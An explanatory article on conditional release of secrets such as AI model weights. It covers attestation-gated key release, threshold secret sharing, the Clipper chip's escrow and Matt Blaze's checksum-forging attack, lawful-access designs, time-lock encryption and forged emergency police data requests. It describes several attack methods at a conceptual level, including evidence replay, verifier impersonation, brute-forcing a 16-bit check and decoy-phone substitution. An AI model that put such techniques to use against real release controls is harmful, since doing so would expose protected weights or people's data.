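# Falsified Trigger Conditions in Emergency Access and Conditional Release of AI Model Weights

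## How conditional release works and what it means to falsify a trigger

Conditional release gives someone access to an AI model, a cryptographic key or command authority only once a stated condition holds. The condition may be an emergency, a machine in an approved state, a user who has passed vetting, a test result, or the agreement of several keyholders. These arrangements are if-then commitments, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s term for rules that set in advance what happens when a predefined condition is met. Their shared weakness is that whoever controls the release rarely sees the condition itself and relies instead on a signature, a document, a test score or a clock, all of which an adversary can tamper with.

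Suppose an AI company wants to sell a bank the use of its best model, but the bank will not let its data leave its building. Running the model on the company's servers would require the bank to send its data there, while handing the model over would put the company's most valuable asset in the bank's hands. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a design meant to satisfy both sides. The company ships the encrypted model to the bank's data centre, and a key-release service sends the key only after a check on the machine that will run the model. In May 2026, NVIDIA announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers protected this way, with models from SpaceXAI to follow.

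NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps for releasing a model's decryption key. The model's maker builds and signs the software image that will run the model, encrypts the model, and writes the policy for releasing the key. The bank's operator starts that image on a protected virtual machine. A checking program then sends the machine a nonce, a number used only for this exchange. The machine returns an attestation, a hardware-signed statement that includes the nonce and identifies what the machine is running. The checking program compares this statement with the expected values. A key broker sends the key only after confirming who is asking and what the check concluded. A recording of an earlier successful answer would fail the check because it contains the wrong nonce.

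### Why a release of weights is different

The key protects the model's weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who holds them in readable form can run the model on their own hardware and alter it.

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, noted in a 2024 report on open models that developers who publish weights can neither withdraw access nor moderate use. A hosting site can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central host to switch off. Built-in safeguards can also be removed. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, in an experiment cited in *A Multi-Tiered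 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

When users access a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can update the filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can reverse the release. Very large models are a partial exception because, as NTIA noted, their users tend to rely on commercial data centres, which a legal takedown demand could target.

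The encrypted model in the bank's data centre falls somewhere in between. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* provides for an emergency disablement that stops further key release, so the company keeps real control over the keys. But if a readable copy of the weights gets out of the protected machine, withholding keys won't stop anyone from using it.

### Four parts, and an attack on each

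Any mechanism of this kind has four parts: a condition, evidence for it, a verifier that checks the evidence, and a release. For the bank, the condition is that the weights will be readable only inside a machine nobody has tampered with. The evidence is the signed statement, the verifier is the program that checks it, and the release is sending the key.

Internet engineers use a similar division. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a machine that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" that decides how to act on the appraisal. The aim is to establish that the machine is in a good state, "for some value of 'good'". The machine can transmit only claims about its state, and an adversary can exploit the gap between those claims and the state itself.

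An adversary can fake the evidence by forging a document or by corrupting the component that takes the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require that the part of a machine under inspection be unable to cause false readings in the part that inspects it.

An adversary can also **deceive or impersonate the verifier**. To deceive it, a compromised machine might pass along genuine evidence that doesn't describe its current state, such as a healthy machine's answer or its own answer from last month. The nonce guards against old answers, but preventing the use of another machine's answer requires a secure link between the evidence and the machine it describes. To impersonate the verifier, the adversary sends the keyholder a favourable verdict in the verifier's name. Keyholders usually defend against this by storing the true verifier's public key and checking every verdict against it.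 A cautious keyholder can also require the verifier to prove its own good state first.

A requester can also **bring the condition about on purpose**. Suppose that an override unlocks during a blackout. Someone who wants the override can cause a blackout, and then all the evidence is true and the verifier makes no mistake. This still counts as a falsified trigger, because the people who wrote the rule meant an emergency that the requester did not arrange. The boundary is not sharp. A company that works hard to make its model pass a safety test has also brought the condition about, but nobody should call that forgery if the model really is safer.

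Finally, an adversary can **bypass the check** by stealing the weights from the developer's servers, for example, or by copying them out of memory after an honest release. This may be the worst outcome, but it does not falsify the trigger, because nobody was deceived into believing that the condition held. A stricter verifier would not have helped. Preventing theft requires better security for the weights, whereas falsified triggers call for better judgement about when to release them.

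### False release and false refusal

A verifier can err by granting access when the condition does not hold (a *false release*) or by denying or delaying access when it does (a *false refusal*).

According to *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024), granting access too freely can spread unsecured models around the world with no way to retract them, while granting it too cautiously prevents valuable uses, delays safety research and concentrates power among those who control access. Discussions of AI security tend to focus on the first risk.

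False refusals can occur without an adversary. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways an attestation can fail: the evidence does not satisfy the verifier, the verdict does not satisfy the relying party, or the verifier is unreachable. Even an uncompromised, working machine fails attestation whenever a network outage cuts it off from the verifier. In NVIDIA's design, a routine firmware update can also cause a false refusal, because the verifier rejects firmware that does not match its reference values until someone updates them.

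How sure should a verifier be before releasing? Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the condition really holds. Let *R* be the cost of a false release and *F* the cost of a false refusal. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × R < p × F, which is the same as p > R / (R + F).

If a false release and a false refusal are equally harmful, the verifier should release whenever the trigger condition is more likely than not to have been met. If a false release is 99 times as harmful, as it might be for weights that nobody can recall, the required probability rises to 99%. If a false refusal is nine times as harmful, it drops to 10%.

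Emergencies are difficult because they affect both sides of this inequality. Refusing access in a real emergency may lead to deaths, so *F* is large and the threshold for release falls. There is also little time to check, so *p* stays close to the verifier's initial estimate. An adversary who understands this does not need especially convincing evidence, because it may be enough to make the stakes look high and the deadline short. Requiring near-certainty every time would only replace false releases with false refusals in the emergencies the route was built for.

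Making the release easier to undo is more promising. Revocable access lowers *R*, so a verifier can act on weaker evidence. With published weights, *R* includes every future use of the model by anyone, however urgent the release is.

### Escrow and threshold schemes

In the cases so far, the owner of the model controls the key. Often the parties do not trust each other enough for that, so they use escrow. They place the key, the code or the weights with a third party who must hand them over when an agreed condition is met. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a proposal for AI called model locking. AI chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could deploy the model without approval from an outside body, perhaps a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators.

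Escrow settles who decides, but it also creates a single office that can be deceived and a single safe that can be lost. The same proposal therefore allows for several parties who must authorise a release jointly. In this threshold, or *k*-of-*n*, scheme, any *k* of the *n* holders can authorise a release together, but no fewer.

In 1979, Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* showed how to do this with arithmetic instead of padlocks. Letting any six of eleven scientists open a cabinet, while keeping out any five, takes 462 padlocks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas Shamir's method gives each scientist one number.

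Shamir's secret sharing relies on the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The line's value is 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2, which becomes 2, and 16 at x = 3, which becomes 5. The three holders receive the shares (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5), and the secret is the line's value at x = 0.

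Suppose the first two holders meet. From x = 1 to x = 2, the height changes from 10 to 2, so the slope is −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. The other two pairs also get 7.

Suppose the first holder tries to recover the secret alone, knowing only that the line passes through (1, 10). If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on up to a secret of 10 with a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one line, and because the slope was chosen at random, all eleven remain equally likely. The holder therefore learns nothing about the secret from this share, regardless of computing power.

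For larger *k*, the line becomes a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, and at least *k* points are needed to determine it. Real schemes use a far larger prime than 11. In Shamir's version, the whole key exists briefly whenever the holders combine their shares. Newer methods let the holders jointly compute a signature or decrypt a file without assembling the key. NIST, the US standards institute, has called for public submissions of such schemes.

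The scheme guarantees that a group with too few shares learns nothing about the secret, but not that a group with enough shares has a good reason to combine them. Any two valid shares give 7, whether their holders met because of a real emergency, a forged one or a bribe. In Shamir's example, signing a company cheque requires three executives' shares, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. But an outsider who fools three honest executives can get a cheque signed without any accomplices, and thieves exploited much the same weakness at the cryptocurrency platforms Bybit and Drift.

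The protection that extra holders add depends on whether an adversary must fool each one separately. Suppose, for illustration, that an adversary has a 10% chance of fooling any one holder, and that each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable in a real emergency. The middle column covers the case where all three holders rely on the same source of evidence, such as a single screen or report, which the adversary has a 10% chance of corrupting.

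| Approvals needed | False release, holders judge separately | False release, one shared evidence source | False refusal of a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 27.1% |

A higher threshold adds a great deal of safety when holders judge separately, but none when they rely on a shared source. It increases false refusals in both cases. The top row shows that three holders, any of whom can act alone, are easier to fool than one. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, also caution against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security. More shares give an attacker more places to try, and much depends on whether the holders have independent weaknesses.

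### Questions to put to any mechanism

A police data request and an encrypted model have little in common on the surface, but the same five questions apply to both.

- What does the mechanism actually inspect, and how far is that from the condition it is supposed to establish?
- Who inspects it, and could somebody deceive or impersonate them?
- If there are several checks, are they independent, or do they lean on a shared evidence source?
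- Is there a time delay, a fixed wait between approval and effect in which someone could notice a mistake and cancel?
- Can anyone undo the release afterwards?

The answers are mixed for the bank's encrypted model. A checking program inspects signed measurements of hardware and software, which is fairly close to inspecting the condition itself. The key broker also checks the requester's identity, but it relies on the checking program's verdict about the state of the machine, so only one check covers that state. NVIDIA's published flow has no waiting period between a successful check and the sending of the key. The company can stop issuing keys, but it cannot recall weights that someone has already copied.

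## Key escrow: the Clipper chip and later designs

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed an encryption standard that would keep calls and computer data secret from everyone except investigators with lawful authority. It relied on key escrow, in which the government would hold a copy of every device's key and use it only for authorised wiretaps. The programme was over by the end of the decade, but governments kept asking for similar systems, and cryptographers have since published attacks on escrow schemes and designs meant to resist them.

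### How Clipper worked

The proposal was a response to the TSD-3600, a $1,295 device that AT&T announced in 1992. It fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Matt Blaze (2011) recalls from his early days as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative, and AT&T agreed to rebuild its product around it. The central component was the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant chip that ran a classified cipher called Skipjack.

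No one was required to buy the Clipper chip. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) reports that the government hoped its own bulk orders would make the chip the national standard without a new law, and that the Justice Department alone acquired 9,000 of the redesigned devices.

Two Clipper devices began each call by agreeing on a session key, an 80-bit secret number used only for that call. Each chip also had a permanent unit key, set at manufacture. The government would split every unit key between two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department. If the unit key were 1011, for example, one agent might get the random string 0110 and the other 1101, which has a 1 wherever the random string differs from the key. Writing a 1 wherever the two halves differ, and a 0 elsewhere, gives back 1011. Either half alone is a random string, so recovering the key takes both. This is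 a two-of-two threshold scheme, related to Shamir's but simpler.

To link each call to the escrowed keys, the sending chip transmitted a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) along with the call. The LEAF contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, a copy of the session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum calculated from the other contents to reveal tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all the chips.

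An investigator with a wiretap would record the call and the LEAF, decrypt the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number. The investigator would then send that number, with evidence of authorisation, to the two agents. Each agent would return half of the unit key. The reassembled unit key would decrypt the session key, which would decrypt the call.

Key escrow would fail if users could leave out the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), so the designers built the receiving chip not to decrypt anything until it had received a LEAF that passed a validity check.

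Clipper had two trigger conditions. The escrow agents were supposed to release their halves of a chip's key only for a lawful wiretap, and the receiving chip was supposed to decrypt only if investigators could also recover the session key.

### The 16-bit check

Most critics of Clipper asked why anyone should trust the government with the keys, or what a secret cipher might conceal. Blaze used hardware to test whether someone could use the cipher while sending investigators nothing useful. The NSA had given him a prototype card containing a version of the chip and had agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

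Blaze (1994) explained in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not decrypt the encrypted copy of the session key to check that it was correct. It could test only the checksum.

This test caught obvious cheats, such as a LEAF from an earlier session or one with a single bit altered. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so any random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender could test random strings on their own card until one passed. The receiving chip would accept that string and decrypt the message, but an investigator who decrypted the string would find a random serial number and a random key.

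Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds on the prototype card, so a search took about 42 minutes on average. Sixty cards working in parallel would bring that under 45 seconds. Blaze concluded that the method was probably impractical for live calls, since callers would not wait 42 minutes to connect. The delay mattered much less for email, fax and stored files. He built the attack into a small file-encryption program that ran the search in the background, where the user barely noticed it.

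Blaze also found that two people could avoid sending a LEAF if they agreed to both modify their software. This was easier than forging a LEAF and harder to prevent, but forgery required only one dishonest user, because an unsuspecting correspondent's chip would accept the forged LEAF.

In trigger terms, this was a false release by the receiving chip. The chip had the required evidence, a correct checksum, but the condition was false because investigators could not recover the key. Blaze did not attack the split between the two agencies and did not need to. The split protected users from an official who wanted to read calls without authority, but it could not stop a user from sending a LEAF that was useless to every official.

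Splitting the key between two agencies may have offered less protection than it seemed to, even for its intended purpose. Both agencies would have received the same serial number and claim of authorisation from the same investigators. If each judged from that paperwork alone, a forgery good enough for one would probably have satisfied the other.

Most of the repairs Blaze considered for this flaw would have harmed honest users. Slowing each check to two seconds would have made a forger's search about 50 times longer, but it would also have delayed every legitimate call. If chips shut down after too many bad LEAFs, an adversary could inject noise into the line and disable an honest user's device, causing a false refusal instead of a false release. A longer checksum was a more robust fix. At the speed Blaze measured, 32 bits would have raised the average search on one card from 42 minutes to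 about five years. But the LEAF had no spare room, so the designers would have had to either enlarge it and re-engineer much of the system, or take 16 bits from the encrypted session key and leave investigators to find the missing bits by trial, which might have added a few seconds to each wiretap.

NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective of giving users very secure communications while still allowing lawful wiretaps. That was a fair defence of the telephone product, because an attack that took 42 minutes was too slow for phone calls. It was much weaker for the card Blaze had tested, which was mainly meant to protect email and files. Blaze understood that the NSA would add features to later devices to discourage the attack. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, found further attacks on Clipper and on several rival designs, including a software-based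 one.

Blaze's result reached the front page of the *New York Times* on 2 June 1994, but it did not end the programme by itself. As Monteiro points out, nobody ever found a flaw in Clipper that exposed users' encrypted data. The organised opposition was mostly about privacy and economics. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and American companies doubted that foreign customers would buy products to which only the US government had a key. In a 1996 report commissioned by Congress, the National Research Council judged US cryptography policy inadequate for an information society. Blaze himself thinks Clipper would have failed even with a robust LEAF, because the database of keys was an attractive target and the scheme required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. The government tried again with software versions under the name "key recovery",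 then gave up and relaxed its export rules. AT&T was the only company to bring a full Clipper product to market.

### The general case against escrow

In 1997, Hal Abelson and other computer scientists published a report on the risks that key recovery and key escrow pose regardless of flaws in any one chip. A larger group published "Keys Under Doormats" on the same subject in 2015, after Apple, Google and WhatsApp had announced encryption by default and the FBI had begun to warn that investigators were "going dark". Monteiro counts both reports among the canonical texts of the debate.

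Both reports warn that whoever holds the keys to millions of devices must guard them against thieves, dishonest employees, and outsiders who persuade an honest employee to use them. The keys must also stay accessible, because investigators will need them every day.

The 2015 report added an objection that hardly arose in Clipper's time. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal now use forward secrecy, in which each session has its own key and the devices discard it promptly afterwards. Someone who breaks into a phone today therefore can't read everything its owner sent last year. Escrow gives up much of this protection because somebody must remain able to recover those keys.

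The theft of a decryption key is also hard to detect. An analysis from the Cato Institute compares decryption keys with the keys software companies use to sign their updates, which are also valuable to thieves. To exploit a signing key, a thief has to put false software on a victim's device, where the victim or a security company may find it and have the key revoked. Someone with a stolen decryption key, however, can read stolen data in private for years.

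Supporters of exceptional access, the field's term for lawful entry to encrypted data, reply that these arguments apply only to the designs proposed so far. The cryptographer Joan Feigenbaum has correctly observed, in a passage that Monteiro quotes, that nobody has shown that every useful form of access carries unacceptable risk. The lack of such a proof is a good reason for research, but not for deploying any particular design, because its supporters still have to answer the objections about its keys, staff and checks.

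Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, suggested in 2018 that governments could do without a store of keys. A messaging company usually controls the system that tells each phone who is in a conversation, so it could answer a lawful request by adding an investigator to the chat and suppressing the notification. Landau (2018), in *Exceptional Access*, praised their principles but rejected this proposal because it works only if the company deliberately shows users an incomplete, and therefore false, list of who is listening. She also noted that outsiders had recently been able to refute an alarming newspaper story about WhatsApp because the company had published how its system worked.

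### Proving possession of a phone

Giving investigators access to data on a locked phone is easier than giving them access to messages in transit, because they usually have the phone. In 2018, the software developer Ray Ozzie proposed a scheme called CLEAR that relies on this. According to Columbia Engineering, each phone would store its own passcode in encrypted form, and only the manufacturer would have the key. After seizing a phone and obtaining a court's authorisation, police would retrieve the encrypted passcode from the lock screen and send it to the manufacturer. Trusted employees would decrypt it inside a secure vault and send back the passcode, which the police would use to unlock that one phone.

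The cryptographer Eran Tromer found a flaw as soon as he saw Ozzie's scheme presented. As Monteiro recounts it, nothing in the protocol verified that the code on a seized phone's screen belonged to that phone. A criminal could let the police seize a decoy that displayed the code from somebody else's stolen phone. The police would obtain the passcode in good faith and type it into the decoy, which would send it to the criminal. The court order and the encrypted passcode could both be genuine, and the manufacturer could decrypt the passcode correctly, but it would belong to a different phone. Remote attestation has to guard against the same substitution.

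In *Ray Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor*, Schneier (2018) complained more broadly that the difficulty lies in the technical and procedural systems that have to surround a backdoor, and that designing the backdoor itself is not hard.

Stefan Savage's *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018) specifies those surroundings in more detail than Ozzie does. The phone keeps a copy of its passcode in a component that its ordinary software can write to but not read. The access mechanism works only after police have held the phone for an extended period. The manufacturer must authorise unlocking each device individually, and there is no master key. Anyone who later switches on the phone sees a message that the mechanism has been used.

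The waiting period rules out a quick, secret copy while the owner is in another room. It also makes mass surveillance impractical, because an agency would have to seize and store every phone it wanted to read. The evidence for this requirement is close to the condition itself, since a device can measure how long someone has held it in the required state much more reliably than a distant clerk can judge a letter.

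But a thief who keeps the device through the wait passes the same possession test as the police. Only the manufacturer's approval distinguishes the police from the thief, and the manufacturer must base that approval on a court order and the identity of its sender. Savage's design therefore still depends on the manufacturer's staff recognising a genuine order, the manufacturer's vault protecting the authorisation keys, and the hardware enforcing the wait. Savage outlined ways to counter Tromer's impersonation attack but did not present a complete protocol that included them.

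Savage compared the risk to the manufacturer's keys with the risk that software companies already accept for their update-signing keys. The cryptographer Matthew Green objected that a company signs updates perhaps once a month, whereas unlock requests would arrive all day. More employees would need access, and each request would give a forger another chance. Savage answered that the company could require several people to approve each use and keep records for auditors. Mayank Varia, also a cryptographer, suggested processing unlock requests only as often as software updates. This would reduce the exposure and add a time delay, but an investigator searching for a kidnapped child might regard a monthly schedule as a false refusal.

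"Judge, Jury and Encryptioner" describes a scheme intended to remove the manufacturer from the decision. A set of custodians, such as courts and non-profit organisations, must jointly support a request. The police must then find randomly chosen members of the public and get physical access to their devices before they can unlock the suspect's phone. Recruiting these strangers takes too much effort for any agency to do it thousands of times in secret. It also makes it less likely that everyone who approves a request relies on the same source of evidence, at least if the strangers look into the request rather than simply obey an officer. The designers concede that the scheme fails against a government willing to coerce all the custodians and silence the selected citizens.

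These remain proposals. The disputes Monteiro describes in early 2026 are mostly about legal orders. Britain ordered Apple to disable end-to-end encryption for iCloud data. Apple withdrew the feature there and challenged the order. Britain reportedly agreed to drop the order after American officials intervened, but news accounts later described a second one limited to British citizens' data. European Union legislators softened a proposal that would have required companies to scan messages on users' devices.

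### Putting the warrant on a public record

Possession cannot serve as the test for messages, because investigators want to intercept them remotely. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer looked for another test in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021). They wanted decryption to be impossible unless the police had first published a record of their warrant on a public ledger, which anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit. They wanted this to hold even if someone had stolen the police's keys or the police and the judge were conspiring.

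Their more practical design works only for messages that people send after a warrant takes effect. It runs in four steps.

1. A judge checks a proposed warrant against limits that everyone agreed in advance, such as a cap on the number of targets, and signs it.
2. The police post an encrypted form of the warrant on the ledger, with whatever summary the rules require. They attach a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the judge signed the warrant, that the warrant is within the limits and that the summary matches it.
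3. Every sender's app fetches the latest posting and encrypts each message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. The police copy opens only if the message falls within the scope of a posted warrant. For everyone else's messages, it reveals nothing.
4. The app attaches another zero-knowledge proof that it prepared both copies correctly from the same message.

Green and colleagues call the police copy a "law enforcement access field" (LEAF), Clipper's term. Their fourth step fixes a flaw in Clipper, whose chips could not verify that a LEAF contained the right key and relied on a 16-bit checksum instead. In their design, anyone can verify that the police copy contains the real message, and no feasible amount of guessing will produce a false proof. As Green and colleagues acknowledge, two criminals can still encrypt a message with their own software before putting it into the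 system, and the police would then get a message they couldn't read.

After a crime, the police usually want messages that suspects have already sent. When those messages were encrypted, nobody could know which warrants would exist later. A conventional escrow system solves this problem by keeping a key that opens everything, which Green and colleagues designed their system to avoid. They instead use **witness encryption**, in which the sender encrypts a message under a statement and anyone who holds a proof of that statement, called the witness, can decrypt it, so no one stores a key.

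In their retrospective design, the police have to prove all of the following to open a message.

- The judge's key signed the warrant.
- The warrant is within the agreed limits.
- The message's metadata, such as its sender and recipient, falls within the warrant's scope.
- The required summary of the warrant is on the public ledger.

The design needs *extractable* witness encryption, under which anyone who learns something about the message must have a valid proof. Ordinary witness encryption guarantees secrecy only if no valid proof exists. Here the proof is the judge's signature on a warrant, and some string of digits would always count as that signature, whether or not the judge has ever produced it. A proof therefore exists before anyone has issued a warrant, so the ordinary guarantee never applies.

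Extractable witness encryption is a very demanding tool, and researchers have reason to believe that no version can work for every kind of statement. Green and colleagues show that the difficulty is unavoidable, because any system that gives accountable access to past messages could be turned into extractable witness encryption for a closely related kind of statement. They take this as a sign that retrospective access may be inherently open to abuse. They also say that they are not proposing techniques for deployment, and they describe the known ways to build even the forward-looking design as very inefficient.

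The guarantee is also narrower than "abuse resistant" may suggest. If the police and the judge conspire, they can still issue an improper warrant and read the messages, but this leaves a public trace that would let others notice and have the system's keys replaced. How much others could notice depends on what the summary includes. If the rules require only a count of active warrants, a single improper one would be nearly invisible.

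Bruschi, Esposito and colleagues returned to the idea in *Deflating Mass-Surveillance Attempts in the Post-Snowden Era* (2025), calling it a "conditional backdoor". Witness encryption protects the message key until the authority has logged its request on a blockchain along with proof of a court's approval. Since everyone can then see that proof, the design adds an inner layer of ordinary encryption so that only the authority can recover the key. A proof for one user does not work for another.

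Bruschi and colleagues accept that general witness encryption is still impractical and compare several substitutes that engineers could build now. The table gives their ratings of four.

| Substitute | Prevents opening when the condition does not hold | Leaves a public trace | Withstands manipulation of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware that checks the condition | No | Partly | No |
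| Committee whose members pay a penalty for cheating | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Committee tied to a future block of the chain (McFly) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary threshold decryption, with no blockchain | Partly | Yes | No |

The last column concerns an adversary who builds a private version of the ledger containing the required warrant and presents it to the decryption mechanism as the real one. The "Yes" for McFly in the first column seems generous, because Bruschi and colleagues note that a dishonest committee could decrypt in private and leave no trace. All three committee designs have this weakness. They rely on the expectation that too few members will collude, rather than on a mathematical guarantee, so they are threshold schemes with better record-keeping. Bruschi and colleagues favour combining secure hardware with a public record and a period in which anyone can challenge a release.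 Penalties might deter cheating in such a system, but a successful challenge could not undo the disclosure of the message.

### Waiting for a date

A set date is a much simpler release condition than a lawful warrant, and cryptography for it is already in use. Time-lock encryption aims to produce a file that nobody can open before a chosen time and anybody can open afterwards. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler) traces the idea to Tim May, who proposed in 1993 that a trusted third party could hold the key until the date. In 1996, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner replaced the third party with a puzzle that takes a long, unavoidable sequence of calculations to solve. A puzzle requires no trust in anyone, but someone with a faster machine than the sender expected can open the file early, and someone who never starts the calculations can't open it even after the date has passed.

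The tlock scheme again relies on third parties, but on many of them. A group of organisations called the League of Entropy runs a network, drand, whose members hold shares of a signing key. At regular intervals, enough members jointly sign the current round number and publish the signature. Tlock combines these signatures with identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key (Gailly and colleagues, 2023). The sender encrypts a file to the number of a future round. The network's signature on that number is the matching private key, so anyone who has the file can open it once the network publishes the signature.

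Rounds on the main network are three seconds apart, according to drand's *tlock* documentation, so a sender who wants a file to open in a week picks the one 201,600 rounds ahead. An adversary gains nothing by changing a computer's clock, because decryption does not depend on it.

The signature proves only that enough members of the network have signed a particular number. The sender has to trust them not to sign it early. If enough of them colluded, they could produce the signature for a round years ahead and secretly open the file. The network also has to be running on the release date. If it has closed down by then and its signing key is gone, the file can never be opened, and nobody can appeal this false refusal.

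Time-lock encryption is the closest to everyday use of the mechanisms here that go beyond ordinary escrow. drand (2023) announced support for it on the main network in March 2023, with tools for the command line and the browser. The network is production-ready according to its documentation, but one *tlock* library, written in Rust, is unaudited according to its own page.

Gailly and colleagues suggest using the scheme for embargoed legal documents and for reports of security flaws that will become public on an agreed day. They also describe a conditional transfer of assets, in which an owner encrypts the private keys to some funds so that an heir can decrypt them after a year. If the transfer becomes unnecessary, the owner moves the funds before that date, and the heir's keys open an empty account.

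In that last example, the owner can cancel the time delay, but only by moving the money before the lock opens. Someone who has distributed a time-locked copy of a document has no equivalent way to cancel. A time lock on a model's weights would therefore schedule their publication, and the sender could not stop it after learning that the release was a mistake.

### Valid records and true ones

Suppose a police officer invents an informant, and a judge believes the story and signs a warrant. The retrospective design of Green and colleagues would still allow the message to be decrypted, because all four of its conditions hold: the judge's signature verifies, the warrant is within the limits, the message is within the warrant's scope, and the summary is on the ledger. No component has malfunctioned, but none of the conditions tests whether the informant exists.

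Cryptography can prove that a record exists, that the holder of a certain key signed it, and that it is older than some moment, but it cannot verify what the record describes. Savage's waiting period proves to the manufacturer that somebody held a phone for long enough, but not why. A drand signature comes closest to proving its own condition, but only because the condition is that a date has arrived, which happens whether or not there is an emergency.

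Someone therefore has to check the facts independently of the cryptography. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) includes such a check in its design. Each use of the backdoor targets a single device and must appear in a public log, so anyone can count the uses. A human board then checks that every entry is backed by a genuine, legal warrant naming an individual suspected of a serious crime, and it has the power to stop abuse. The board is a second verifier with different evidence from the first if it investigates the basis for each warrant and doesn't just confirm the signature. People who send forged police requests to technology companies rely on recipients checking only whether a request looks official.

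When the board reviews a release matters as much as how carefully it does so. If each release opens only one phone, reading the log afterward is very useful, because it can expose a dishonest officer and prevent many later intrusions. A log would be much less useful for AI model weights, which nobody can recall once they are out, so someone would have to check the facts before releasing the key.

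## Forged emergency data requests

When someone's life is in danger, police in the United States can use an emergency data request to ask a technology company for a user's data without going to a judge first. The company decides whether to answer. Impostors also send these requests, and at this point the data is protected only by an employee reading the message in a hurry, not by cryptography.

### What the emergency route leaves out

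The ordinary rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Investigators generally need a warrant to get the contents of messages. For records about an account, such as its logs, they can get a court order by offering specific facts to show that the records are relevant to an investigation. A subpoena, which some agencies can issue without a judge, is enough for basic details such as a customer's name, address and means of payment.

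The emergency exception is a clause that lets a provider give a government body a customer's records if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A similar clause, which FindLaw reproduces, covers the contents of messages. Disclosure is voluntary under both clauses.

Read literally, the trigger condition is the company's belief in an emergency, not the emergency itself. A company thoroughly deceived by an impostor may therefore release data wrongly without breaking the law. Congress also loosened the test for customer records in 2006. Until then, a provider needed a *reasonable* belief in an *immediate* danger. Since then, a good-faith belief has been enough, and the danger need not be immediate.

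Unlike a warrant, an emergency request doesn't go before a judge who would ask for the facts, and it leaves much less time for anyone to check them. Ordinary requests may take days to process, according to TechSpot. There is also no court copy that a company could compare with the request it received. The Attorney General must report emergency disclosures to Congress every year, but only those made to the Justice Department, which excludes disclosures to local police and to impostors.

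The user might have recognised a stalker behind the request, but often isn't told about it until after the disclosure. Under OpenAI's data request policy (2026), for example, the company normally notifies users before disclosing their data but may withhold notice in an emergency.

### The public record

In March 2022, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that hackers were sending emergency data requests from police email accounts they had broken into (KrebsOnSecurity, 2022). One request asked the chat platform Discord for the internet address history of accounts linked to an 18-year-old in Indiana. Discord complied. It told Krebs it had confirmed that the request came from a genuine police account, and had learned only later that an intruder was using it.

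Apple and Meta had apparently made the same mistake. *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by the South China Morning Post, cites three unnamed people and reports that the companies disclosed data including customers' addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses in mid-2021. Apple responded by referring to its guidelines. Meta's spokesman said the company had worked with police over suspected fraudulent requests "in this case", which comes close to a confirmation. The impostors used such data to break into victims' accounts and to extort women and minors, according to later Bloomberg reporting summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

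The problem persisted in November 2024, when the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned American companies of an increase in criminal forum posts about such requests. In one case the notice describes, PayPal rejected an impostor's forged international legal request, which cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number. The notice does not explain how PayPal recognized the forgery, which would be useful for other companies to know.

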